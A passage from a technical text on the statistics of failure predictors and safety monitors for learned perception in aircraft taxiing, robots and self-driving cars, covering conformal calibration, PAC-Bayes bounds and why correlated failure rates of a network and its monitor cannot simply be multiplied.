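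A bound on the average miss rate may be enough for a single driver, who will probably meet at most one dangerous situation. Luo and colleagues concede that it is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. They are concerned about warning failures that occur together, but a shared threshold is a problem even if the failures are independent, because if the company calibrates once and installs the threshold in every car, a bad calibration affects the whole fleet.

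In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) tested conformal predictors on a simple artificial task. The predictors met a 5 per cent target on average, but many individual ones exceeded it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrated a monitor on ten different sets of 50 unsafe trajectories, tested it on 500 trajectories, and measured a miss rate below the target. This supports the claim that the miss rate meets the target on average. But with a 5 per cent target, each calibration on 50 failures has a 28 per cent chance of producing a monitor that misses more than 5 per cent of failures.

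### From a threshold to a safety theorem

Sinha and colleagues combine conformal calibration with their fallback controller to bound the safety of the whole taxiing system. They proceed in four steps.

The method begins with the error set, which is its perception contract. In the taxiing test, the set contains heading errors of up to 7 degrees and cross-track errors of up to 1.3 metres. A larger set makes the controller more cautious in normal operation because it has to allow for larger errors, while a smaller set makes the system switch to the fallback more readily.

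Next they collect calibration runs and record the score at the first time step in each run when the error leaves the set. These scores form the calibration set A. Later failed steps in the same run are not independent evidence, so including them would break exchangeability. An alarm at the first failed step is still early enough for the controller's proof to hold.

At every step of a new run, the algorithm compares the current score with the scores in A and raises an alarm if the current score ranks high enough. This is the threshold rule described above, with δ as the tolerated miss rate. Checking at every step does not weaken the bound, because earlier checks can only add alarms.

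Finally, they combine the bound on the miss rate with the controller's proof. The vehicle stays safe unless perception fails and the predictor is silent, so

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV(P, P′).

Here |A| is the number of failures in the calibration set, and the last term allows for differences between the failures in calibration, P, and those in service, P′.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula because the proof starts from the product P(failed) × P(silent | failed) and replaces the first factor with 1. This is the third option described earlier for the first term of the risk bound. Meeting the earlier budget of 0.002 this way takes at least 499 failures. If the engineers could claim a failure rate of 2 per cent, 9 failures would be enough, or 29 for 95 per cent confidence.

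### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Every run began in clear weather, but in one run out of three, visibility began to deteriorate after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise. The loss of view ranged from slight to almost complete. The predictor's score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

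The threshold was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The measured miss rate stayed below the bound at every tolerance tested, and at a tolerance of 5 per cent the false alarm rate was close to zero. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80 per cent of the runs in which the fallback took over, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway.

The calibration set was small. If perception failed only in bad weather, 100 runs would have contained about 33 failures at most. With 33 failures, a 5 per cent tolerance puts the threshold at the lowest of their scores, and the actual miss rate has an 18 per cent chance of exceeding 5 per cent. The engineers could state with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is at most 8.7 per cent. The test used one calibration set, so it does not show how much the result would vary with another.

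The theorem's limit is also much higher than the one the test results support. If all 900 test runs used the 10 per cent tolerance, then having no unsafe runs supports a limit of 0.33 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, 30 times lower than the theorem's 10 per cent. Part of the difference comes from setting the failure rate to 1 when only a third of the runs had bad weather. Also, an aircraft whose position estimate is wrong by more than 1.3 metres may still stay on the runway. But the lower limit applies only to this aircraft in this simulated weather, and the test required nine times as much data as the calibration.

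### The shift term

TV(P, P′) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If 20 per cent of the failures in service are of a kind that never occurred in calibration, and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.2. A guarantee of 95 per cent then drops to 75 per cent. This reduction is about right if the predictor misses every failure of the new kind.

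Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that no one can bound this distance tightly without further assumptions. Even if 100 failures in service were all of familiar kinds, the distance could still be 0.03 or more by the rule of three.

The distance also covers more than the engineers need. The miss rate depends only on how often the score is below the threshold at the first failed step. They can estimate this frequency in the new conditions only by collecting failures there and counting the misses. They can then recalibrate on those failures and drop the shift term.

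### When an early alarm changes the run

Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which the shift term should be zero. Engineers collect the calibration runs under the same conditions and with the same controller as in service. During these runs, a supervisor that knows the aircraft's true position triggers the fallback as soon as perception fails. Sinha and colleagues claim that failures then have the same distribution in calibration and in service.

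This is not true in general. In service, the aircraft brakes if the predictor raises an alarm before perception fails. The runs that still reach a failure without an alarm are those with low earlier scores, and their scores at the moment of failure will probably be low too. The calibration runs are not selected this way, because the supervisor ignores the predictor in those runs.

One can check whether the safety bound survives by pairing each run in service with an imaginary twin. The twin has the same weather, wind and sensor noise, but the supervisor decides when to intervene. The two runs are identical until the first intervention in either. Now suppose that the run in service ends in an undetected failure:

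1. The predictor has raised no alarm up to and including the first failed step, so the fallback has not intervened.
2. The supervisor has not intervened before that step either, because perception had not yet failed.
3. The two runs are therefore identical up to that step, and the twin fails at the same moment with the same score.
4. That score is below the threshold, since the predictor was silent.

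Every undetected failure in service thus corresponds to a twin that fails with a score below the threshold, which gives

P(failed and silent) ≤ P(twin fails) × P(twin's score below threshold | twin fails).

The twin is exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the last factor is at most k/(n + 1) on average. The safety bound still holds, without a shift term. The argument requires that the predictor affects the aircraft only by raising an alarm, and that the fallback keeps control afterwards.

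The bound on the miss rate itself does not hold in service. Suppose that 50,000 runs include 1,000 whose twins fail, and that 50 of these twins (5 per cent) have scores below the threshold. In 900 of the other 950 runs, an early alarm stops the aircraft before perception fails. If the 50 low-scoring runs raise no earlier alarm, only 100 runs in service reach a failure and half of these failures go undetected, so the miss rate is 50 per cent. The shift term would be at least 0.45, and the formula would guarantee a safety of only about 50 per cent, even though there are still only 50 undetected failures in 50,000 runs.

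Engineers who multiply the failure rate by the miss rate therefore have to take the failure rate from the calibration runs. Here it is 2 per cent, so the joint probability is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The failure rate in service is only 0.2 per cent because the early alarms prevented most failures. Multiplying that by the calibrated miss rate would give 0.0001, a tenth of the true figure.

### Training a predictor with a bound

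Conformal calibration sets the threshold of a finished predictor. Farid and colleagues instead train the predictor to minimise an upper bound on its error. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a probability distribution over predictors rather than to one predictor. They fix a starting distribution and adjust it on N training environments. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of those environments,

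error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/α)) / 2N],

where KL measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point. The error counts missed failures and false alarms together as a share of all runs, so the bound is also a limit on the joint probability of failure and silence. Unlike the conformal average, it holds with a stated confidence for the training set that the engineers actually have.

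In one experiment by Farid and colleagues, a drone flew between obstacles, and the predictor had to warn of a collision early enough for the drone to stop. They used 10,000 simulated environments to train the starting distribution and another 10,000 to adjust it and compute the bound. The bound on the predictor's error was 12.8 per cent, and its measured error was 10.1 per cent. The drone failed in 25.3 per cent of environments, so the bound by itself would allow the predictor to miss about half of the collisions.

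Minimising total error can also produce a useless predictor. In an artificial example, Farid and colleagues set the failure rate at 12.5 per cent and show that the predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm. They therefore derive a second bound, which weights missed failures and false alarms separately and can limit the miss rate alone. This bound depends on the number of failures in the training set, so rare failures remain a problem.

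On a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures in 30 flights, which supports a limit of 24 per cent on its miss rate. In one setting of a similar test, with a robot arm that picked up mugs, it missed 1 of 7 failures. Its total error in that setting was 4 in 30, slightly above the 13 per cent bound, but chance could easily produce that difference in so few trials.

These bounds are too loose for small risks. With 10,000 environments and 95 per cent confidence, the square-root term is at least 0.02 even if training has not moved the distribution. Reducing it to the earlier budget of 0.002 would take about 1.3 million environments. Engineers could instead meet this budget by training the predictor in any way they like and then testing the complete system on 1,500 new runs, provided that none has an undetected failure.

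The Beta calculation above is enough to set one threshold on a fixed score. This is one of the very simple cases that Farid and colleagues exempt from their objection that a conformal method with high confidence is computationally intractable.

### Calibrating on successful runs

Many failure detectors for robots also come with a conformal guarantee, but their designers calibrate them only on successful runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) take this approach with FAIL-Detect, which monitors robot arms that have learned tasks such as folding a towel. Failure here means that the robot does not complete the task. They argue that failures vary so much that collecting a representative set is often infeasible.

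FAIL-Detect computes a score at each time step and learns from successful runs how high the score normally goes at that stage of the task. It then draws an upper limit over time such that a new successful run stays below the limit throughout with probability at least 1 − α. The result is

P(alarm | success) ≤ α,

which bounds false alarms. Xu and colleagues say so themselves.

The same calibration gives no bound on misses because it uses no information about failures. If failed runs produced the same scores as successful ones, a detector with α at 5 per cent could miss 95 per cent of the failures and still satisfy its guarantee. If they produced lower scores, it could miss all of them.

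For the best score in each test, FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. If the false alarm rate in simulation was 5 per cent, the detector missed about 43 per cent of the failures there.

Even the bound on false alarms depends on conditions staying the same. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel or changed its colour, some detectors calibrated in the original setting raised alarms on nearly every successful run. They recommend recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting.

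Most of the newest detectors for robots have the same limitation. *ReAP* (2026) calibrates on successful runs, as Xu and colleagues do, although it adds a second score that predicts future risk. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also sets its thresholds without failure data, and warns that wear or sensor drift can invalidate them. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on familiar tasks and applies the threshold to new ones, where exchangeability holds only approximately.

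The small-sample arithmetic also applies to false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs per task and sets the threshold at their highest score. Nineteen is the fewest runs that can hold the false alarm rate to 5 per cent on average, and the rate for any one calibration set has a 38 per cent chance of being higher. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for sample size and calls its guarantee approximate. With 20 runs, for instance, the uncorrected 95th percentile is the second-highest score, and the average false alarm rate is 2 in 21, or 9.5 per cent.

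*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses successful runs to keep false alarms rare, but notes that guaranteeing failure detection would require failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. Engineers who have both successful and failed runs can set the threshold using the failed runs, then count false alarms on the successful ones, with a Clopper–Pearson limit for both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

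Some recent work does calibrate on the events that the monitor must not miss. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) checks whether a condition holds by measuring how far the current image is from reference images in a network's internal representation. It calibrates on frames in which the condition actually held and, like the method of Sinha and colleagues, uses one score per run, in this case the largest distance. This bounds the probability that the monitor wrongly rejects the condition in at least one frame of a new run under the same circumstances.

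A guarantee about the boxes that an object detector draws may exclude the objects it never finds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that count missed objects from those that cover only objects the detector has matched. Engineers can get the first kind by calibrating the detector's confidence threshold on the share of real objects it finds. They can also enlarge the detector's boxes until the boxes cover the missed objects, but this fails on an image where the detector has found nothing. The paper discusses an earlier study of railway signals in which enlarging the boxes could not bring two of three detectors to the required miss rate.

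## Why separately measured error rates cannot simply be multiplied

A predictor that was literally independent of the network's failures would be useless, because it would be silent just as often when perception fails as when perception works. A safety argument therefore cannot use independence to justify multiplying the network's failure rate from one test by the predictor's miss rate from another. In the invented campaign of 10,000 taxi runs, the predictor was silent in 95 per cent of all runs, so under independence it would also have missed 95 per cent of the failures, but it missed only 5 per cent.

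Multiplying the network's failure rate by the predictor's miss rate gives the right answer if the miss rate is the same for every kind of failure and in every condition, as engineers usually assume. A miss rate measured on one set of failures would then apply to any other set. But scenes that are hard for the network are often hard for the predictor too, so the miss rate may be highest where failures are most common.

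### The term that the product leaves out

Let w(x) be the share of runs that take place in condition x, e(x) the probability that perception fails there, and m(x) the probability that the predictor is silent when it does. Adding up the conditions gives

P(failed and silent) = Σ w(x) e(x) m(x) = E[e × m],

where E is the average over conditions, weighted by how often they occur. The covariance of e and m is defined as E[e × m] − E[e] × E[m], so

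P(failed and silent) = E[e] × E[m] + Cov(e, m).

The covariance is zero if either rate is the same in all conditions. If the predictor misses a larger share of failures in conditions where the network fails more often, the covariance is positive and the product of the averages is lower than the true rate of undetected failures.

Suppose the weather is clear in nine taxi runs out of ten, and the sun shines into the camera in the tenth:

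| | Share of runs | Failure rate | Miss rate | Undetected failures, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
| Glare | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.400% |
| Average or total | 100% | 1.09% | 5.8% | 0.402% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.063 per cent, but the true joint probability is more than six times higher. The system seems to meet the earlier budget of 0.2 per cent comfortably, when in fact it exceeds it twofold. With two conditions, the covariance is the product of their shares and the differences between their rates:

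0.9 × 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.001) × (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.0034,

which is the missing 0.34 per cent.

Careful engineers could easily arrive at the miss rate of 5.8 per cent. Suppose they test the predictor on 1,000 provoked failures, 900 in clear weather and 100 in glare, to match the weather on the route. The predictor misses 18 of the failures in clear weather and 40 of those in glare. But of 1,000 natural failures, about 917 would happen in glare, and the predictor would miss about 369 in total. Multiplying the failure rate by this miss rate of 37 per cent gives the correct rate of undetected failures, 0.40 per cent. The multiplication was sound, but the engineers had weighted the miss rate by how often each kind of weather occurs instead of by how often perception fails in it.

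Multiplying the rates can also overstate the risk of an undetected failure. A predictor that measures brightness might miss only 1 per cent of failures in glare. The product would then be 0.021 per cent, while the true rate of undetected failures would be 0.012 per cent.

Calculating each condition separately helps only if the miss rate is right within each condition. Suppose half of the glare is mild, with a failure rate of 2 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, and half is severe, with a failure rate of 18 per cent and a miss rate of 70 per cent. The plain averages are still 10 and 40 per cent, but undetected failures now occur in 6.4 per cent of runs in glare instead of 4 per cent, and the total for all runs rises to 0.64 per cent.

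### Causes that the two components share

A shared sensor is the simplest way to link the errors, as in the earlier case of rain on the lens. A separate lidar avoids that problem, but fog scatters the lidar's laser light and also blurs the camera's image.

The two components may also have the same gaps in their training. If engineers train both only on clear mornings, the predictor's score on a wet runway at night may be as unreliable as the network's estimate. Label errors can also affect both. If annotators overlook partly hidden pedestrians, the network learns to ignore them, and a predictor trained on the same labels to recognise the network's errors learns that ignoring them was correct.

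A predictor that reads the network's hidden layers depends on the features the network has learned. In the flight-simulator study by Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. If its hidden layers represented the two markings in the same way, a predictor looking for unusual values there would have had nothing to flag.

Some scenes are hard for any system. The detector and the lidar monitor of Buerkle and colleagues used different methods, but both tended to miss occluded objects.

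### What engineers learned from redundant programs

In the 1980s, software engineers studied a similar problem. They hoped to build reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of the same program, since teams that never spoke to each other seemed unlikely to make the same mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the experiments and the theory that followed.

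Eckhardt and Lee supplied the central model in 1985. They define the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the probability that a program fails on it, if one picks the program at random from all those that teams might have written. Two independently written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Two programs can therefore fail independently on any given input and still fail together more often than the product of their failure rates. A failure of the first program suggests that the input is difficult, which makes a failure of the second more likely.

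Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99 per cent of use and never causes a failure. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Across all use, the program's probability of failure is 0.0058. Multiplying this figure by itself gives 0.000034 for two programs, but the true probability that both fail is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. If one program fails, the probability that the other fails too is 64 per cent.

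Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. The same formula applies to a network and a predictor. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, which makes the pair more reliable than the product implies. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one rather contrived experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming one in a real application.

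In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases, comparing the results with those of a further version that they presumed to be correct. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, but the results varied widely, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. We can therefore infer little from a good average about the particular pair of components in a particular aircraft.

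Aircraft makers have treated redundancy with similar caution. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320 family, but that certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch errors in the requirements.

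Knowing both failure rates exactly does not justify multiplying them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, consider two components with known failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005. The components cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, so the joint probability is at most 0.0005. An observer initially treats every value up to that limit as equally likely. The pair then handles 10,000 demands without a joint failure, while the components fail separately about as often as expected. The observer can now be 95 per cent sure that the joint probability is below 0.00018. That bound is still 360 times the product of the two rates, 0.0000005.

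If neither component fails in the 10,000 demands, the observer's limit rises slightly, to 0.000485. From the known rates, the observer expected about 10 failures of one component and 5 of the other. Seeing no failures is more likely if the components fail on the same demands, because fewer demands then involve a failure.

### Why a simple checker has the same problem

The theory of redundant programs may still apply to a failure predictor, even though the predictor does a different job from the network. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) examines a similar case, checkers, which test whether a program's output is acceptable. Popov and Strigini observe that engineers have argued for years about redundant programs but accept checkers as good practice without much debate. Checkers are often simpler than the programs they check, and people expect them to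 make different mistakes. Popov and Strigini agree that such differences are worth pursuing, but show that assessment is no easier than for redundant programs.

Their formula for the probability of an undetected failure contains a covariance between the difficulty of an input and the checker's coverage of it. Since coverage is one minus the miss rate, this is the covariance derived above with its sign reversed. They stress that nobody knows the sign in advance, so the simple product is not a reliable upper or lower bound. They also describe the mistake in the glare example. Testers commonly divide the inputs into classes, estimate coverage in each, and weight the results by each class's frequency, which leaves out the covariance.

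According to Popov and Strigini, a checker's coverage can be defined only for a specified program or population of programs. If the program's faults change, or its users give it different inputs, coverage could in principle take any value between 0 and 1, though they consider the extremes unlikely. An estimate from one setting is useless in another without some argument about how large the error might be, and they find that published experiments usually lack such an argument.

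An error-detection rate measured in testing can sometimes be expected to hold in operation. To measure how well a computer detects errors caused by cosmic rays, for example, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles and the same spatial distribution. Faults then occur more often, but the proportions of the different kinds should stay the same. The engineers still have to check that a second fault does not arrive while the computer is recovering from the first. No such argument exists for design faults, because deliberately inserted bugs may have nothing in common with the real ones. Perception failures are closer to design faults, since they depend on what the network has learned and not on random damage.

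### How often two networks fail together

Redundancy is a common proposal for making the validation of self-driving cars feasible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove that no collisions happen if all road users follow a certain set of rules. A car can follow such rules only if it perceives its surroundings well enough, so its sensing needs its own safety argument. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which builds on this model, concludes that engineers should consider the redundancy of the whole system and the independence of its sensing systems rather than judge a single sensor in isolation, and that they should count only the sensing failures that would make the car break the rules.

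Redundancy is appealing because it seems to need so little testing. If two independent systems must both fail before the car is in danger, each may fail with a probability equal to the square root of the permitted risk. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates that, under its most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a car's perception is much safer than a human driver would take about 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent systems, 52 million would be enough.

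A slight correlation removes most of that saving. If each system fails with a small probability q, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρq + q².

If q is 0.0001 and ρ is 0.01, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is a hundredth of that. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as the product implies. For the self-driving car, a correlation of 0.01 raises the number of images from 52 million to 37 billion.

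Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between small networks that classify images. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained pairs of networks and varied whether the two had the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights.

| | Correlation on EMNIST | Correlation on CIFAR-10 |
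|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training data | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Even when two networks shared only the task, the correlation between their errors on the letters was 0.58. Each network misread about 10 per cent of the letters, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62 per cent of the time.

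These figures matter for failure predictors because one kind is a second network that raises an alarm when it disagrees with the first. A failure then goes undetected only if both networks give the same wrong answer, so the probability that both are wrong is an upper limit on the probability of an undetected failure. However, a correlation of 0.58 makes that limit high.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most uncertain images, the correlation for separately trained networks was about 0.25. For the least uncertain, it was close to 1, so the two networks almost always made their most confident errors together. This is bad for safety because a predictor based on confidence is likely to miss these errors, and a second network will probably not catch them either. Wrong labels may explain some of the effect,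 since two networks that read a mislabelled letter correctly would both count as wrong.

Penalizing shared errors during training helped little. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but also lowered the networks' accuracy on the letters from over 91 to about 72 per cent. The best compromise had a correlation of about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

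Different views of the same object helped more. Five networks each classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle, to simulate different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25. All five were still wrong together on about 3 per cent of the digits, whereas multiplying their individual error rates would give about 0.09 per cent.

Gottschalk and colleagues present these as preliminary results on simple academic datasets, and say that they do not apply directly to combinations of camera, lidar and radar. The networks also erred far more often than a safety-critical system would. But the burden of proof lies with whoever claims independence, and proving it takes many tests. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that if the permitted joint failure probability is 10⁻⁸ and each component fails with probability 10⁻⁴, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about 270 million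 tests, even when the true correlation is zero. Counting joint failures directly takes about 300 million. The two numbers are similar because a correlation this small shows up only when both components fail, and assuming independence was meant to avoid having to count those rare events.

### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Improving the network can also change the miss rate of an unchanged predictor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), using the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a neural network to control steering and speed from camera input, and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor used lidar to track obstacles, estimated their relative speed, and braked if the car came too close. The monitor contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

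Each version of the driver was tested in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default traffic had 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other levels doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the run with the monitor on. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so that an earlier false alarm could not change the rest of the run.

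Coverage here is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. A crash counts against it if the monitor overlooked the obstacle, but also if it braked and the car still hit something. These are the results in default traffic:

| Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
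| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the driver's own crash rate fell by 42 per cent, but the crash rate with the monitor rose slightly. The monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre and failed to prevent 0.12 at stage 2, compared with 0.165 and 0.125 at stage 5. The driver's net improvement therefore came entirely from the kind of crash that the monitor could already prevent.

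With twice as many vehicles on the road and no monitor, the driver crashed 26 per cent less often at stage 5 than at stage 2. With the monitor, in the same traffic, it crashed 18 per cent more often. The car as a whole had become less safe because the driver had not improved in the situations where the monitor missed its errors.

Terrosi and colleagues then calculated the crash rate that engineers would have predicted for stage 5 if they had reused the coverage measured at stage 2. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the prediction was 0.107 crashes per kilometre and the true rate was 0.174, an underestimate of 39 per cent. For default traffic alone, the figures in the table imply an underestimate of 44 per cent.

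The monitor used a different sensor from the driver, shared no training data with it and had no learned features. Its coverage still fell, because the remaining crashes were of kinds it handled badly. Separate hardware removes some causes of linked errors, but the mix of failures can still change.

Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. They chose an immature driver so that there would be enough crashes to count, and even at its best it crashed about once every 3.5 kilometres without the monitor. They say the experiment does not show how common such surprises are, only that a safety argument cannot assume they will not happen. Their monitor could not cause harm, whereas real emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision.

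The five versions came from a single training process, so another process might have shown a different trend. The published results also have no confidence intervals. Each traffic level had 600 runs, and if most ended in a crash, the standard error of the coverage would be about 2 percentage points. The fall from 76 to 57 per cent is much too large to be due to chance, but the small rise in the crash rate in default traffic could be due to chance.

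### What retraining invalidates

In the invented taxi campaign, perception failed in 200 of 10,000 runs and the predictor missed 10 of the failures. Suppose the engineers retrain the network and eliminate 150 failures, all of which the predictor had caught. The network now fails in 50 runs and the predictor still misses 10 of those failures, so the miss rate has risen from 5 to 20 per cent and the joint probability of a failure and a miss is still 0.001. If the engineers multiply the new failure rate by the old miss rate, they will claim 0.00025, a quarter of the true value.

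The system in this example is no less safe than before. It would be less safe if retraining had also introduced five new failures that the predictor misses. The network would then fail in 55 runs instead of 200, but the joint probability would rise to 0.0015. Popov and Strigini state that a change to a component is certain not to raise the joint probability if it corrects some of the component's failures without causing a failure on any input that the component used to handle correctly. Retraining is not guaranteed to meet this condition, because it adjusts the weights that the network uses for every image.

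Engineers can look for new failures by running recorded images through the old and new networks and listing those on which only the new one fails. If the predictor does not flag one of these images, retraining has created an undetected failure. An empty list is some evidence against new failures but does not rule them out, because the new network will steer the aircraft to slightly different positions, where the camera will take pictures that are not in the recordings.

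A conformal threshold also loses its guarantee when the network is retrained. The threshold set earlier was the fifth-lowest score of 99 failures, chosen to keep misses to 5 per cent on average. If retraining eliminates the 80 failures with the highest scores, the predictor misses 4 of the remaining 19, or 21 per cent. If the predictor reads the network's hidden layers, retraining also changes the scores, and the old threshold may be meaningless for the new ones.

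Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must quantitatively reassess the learned component and its monitor together whenever the learned component changes. They acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing the two separately. The requirement is especially awkward for manufacturers who collect fleet data and retrain often, because each update needs new evidence about the failures that remain.

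Using the monitor's alarms to train the driver might make matters worse. The driver would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor recognises, but would get no direct signal about those the monitor misses.

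## Bounds that do not assume independence

Engineers can bound the probability of an undetected failure without knowing how the errors of the network and the predictor are linked. The bound is loose if they know only how often each component errs, and it tightens as they learn which failures the predictor misses and how often those failures occur. The glare example shows how much each piece of knowledge tightens the bound. In that example, perception fails in 1.09 per cent of runs and fails undetected in 0.40 per cent.

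### Two overall rates

Suppose the engineers know only how often perception fails, P(F), and how often the predictor is silent, P(S). The Fréchet inequalities, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, then confine the joint probability to a range:

max(0, P(F) + P(S) − 1) ≤ P(F and S) ≤ min(P(F), P(S)).

Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all, which sets the upper limit. A useful predictor is silent in most runs, perhaps 95 per cent, so the rarer event is a perception failure and the limit is 1.09 per cent, the same as with no predictor. Using the average miss rate for the weather on the route, 5.8 per cent, does not lower the limit either, because 1.09 per cent is still the smaller figure. The predictor lowers the limit only if its average miss rate is below the network's failure rate.

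A reviewer can use the lower limit to identify an impossible claim. If the predictor raised an alarm in only 0.5 per cent of runs, it could catch failures in at most 0.5 per cent of runs. Since 1.09 per cent of runs contain a failure, at least 0.59 per cent would contain an undetected one. This check requires only the failure rate and the alarm rate, which most reports give.

The inequalities hold for any dependence, so they give a wrong limit only if a rate is wrong for the operating conditions. For example, using the clear-day failure rate of 0.1 per cent would give a limit a quarter of the true figure.

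### Miss rates by type of failure

If the engineers sort failures into types and measure a miss rate for each, they can multiply the total failure rate by the highest miss rate to get an upper limit on the rate of undetected failures. The limit holds because the overall miss rate is an average over the types, so it cannot exceed the highest one. If the two types are failures in clear weather and failures in glare, the limit is 0.0109 × 0.40, or 0.44 per cent.

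This limit on the miss rate holds no matter how the mix of types changes. If the sun shone into the camera in half of all runs instead of a tenth, perception would fail in 5.05 per cent of runs, and the limit would rise to 2.02 per cent, just above the true rate of 2.00 per cent. The engineers would have to measure the failure rate again, but not the miss rates.

To support an upper limit of 10 per cent on the miss rate, the method needs 29 failures of each type without a miss, so ten types take 290. But the engineers do not have to split the permitted chance of error among the types, because the highest of the ten limits is too low only if the limit for the worst type is too low, and that has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

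The bound fails if a type is too broad. In the earlier variant with mild and severe glare, undetected failures occurred in 0.64 per cent of runs, and the predictor missed 70 per cent of failures in severe glare. Engineers who treated glare as one type with a miss rate of 40 per cent would still claim a bound of 0.44 per cent, which is too low. If they made severe glare its own type, the bound would be 0.0109 × 0.70, or 0.76 per cent, which is above the actual rate.

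The bound also fails if a new type of failure appears. But if unknown types make up at most 2 per cent of failures, as in the Good–Turing example, and the predictor misses them all, the bound rises only from 0.44 to 0.45 per cent.

### Rates for each condition

The engineers can multiply the share of runs, the failure rate and the miss rate for each condition, then add the results. Clear weather contributes 0.002 per cent and glare 0.400 per cent. The total is exact if the miss rates come from natural failures in each condition. If they come from provoked failures, severe glare may be under-represented among them, and some dependence remains within the condition.

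Applying the Fréchet limit within each condition is one way to bound that remainder. In the example this gives 1.09 per cent again, because the failure rate is below the miss rate in both kinds of weather. The bound is tighter when the predictor misses few failures in the conditions where the network fails most. The brightness-based predictor missed only 1 per cent of failures in glare, so glare contributes at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.10 per cent. Clear weather contributes at most 0.09 per cent, even if the predictor misses every failure there. The total of 0.19 per cent meets the budget of 0.2 per cent, whereas the Fréchet limit from the overall rates would still be 1.09 per cent.

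Engineers can also limit how much the rates vary within a condition. If e is the failure rate and m the miss rate, with bars for their averages, then

Cov(e, m) ≤ √[(e_max − ē)(ē − e_min)(m_max − m̄)(m̄ − m_min)].

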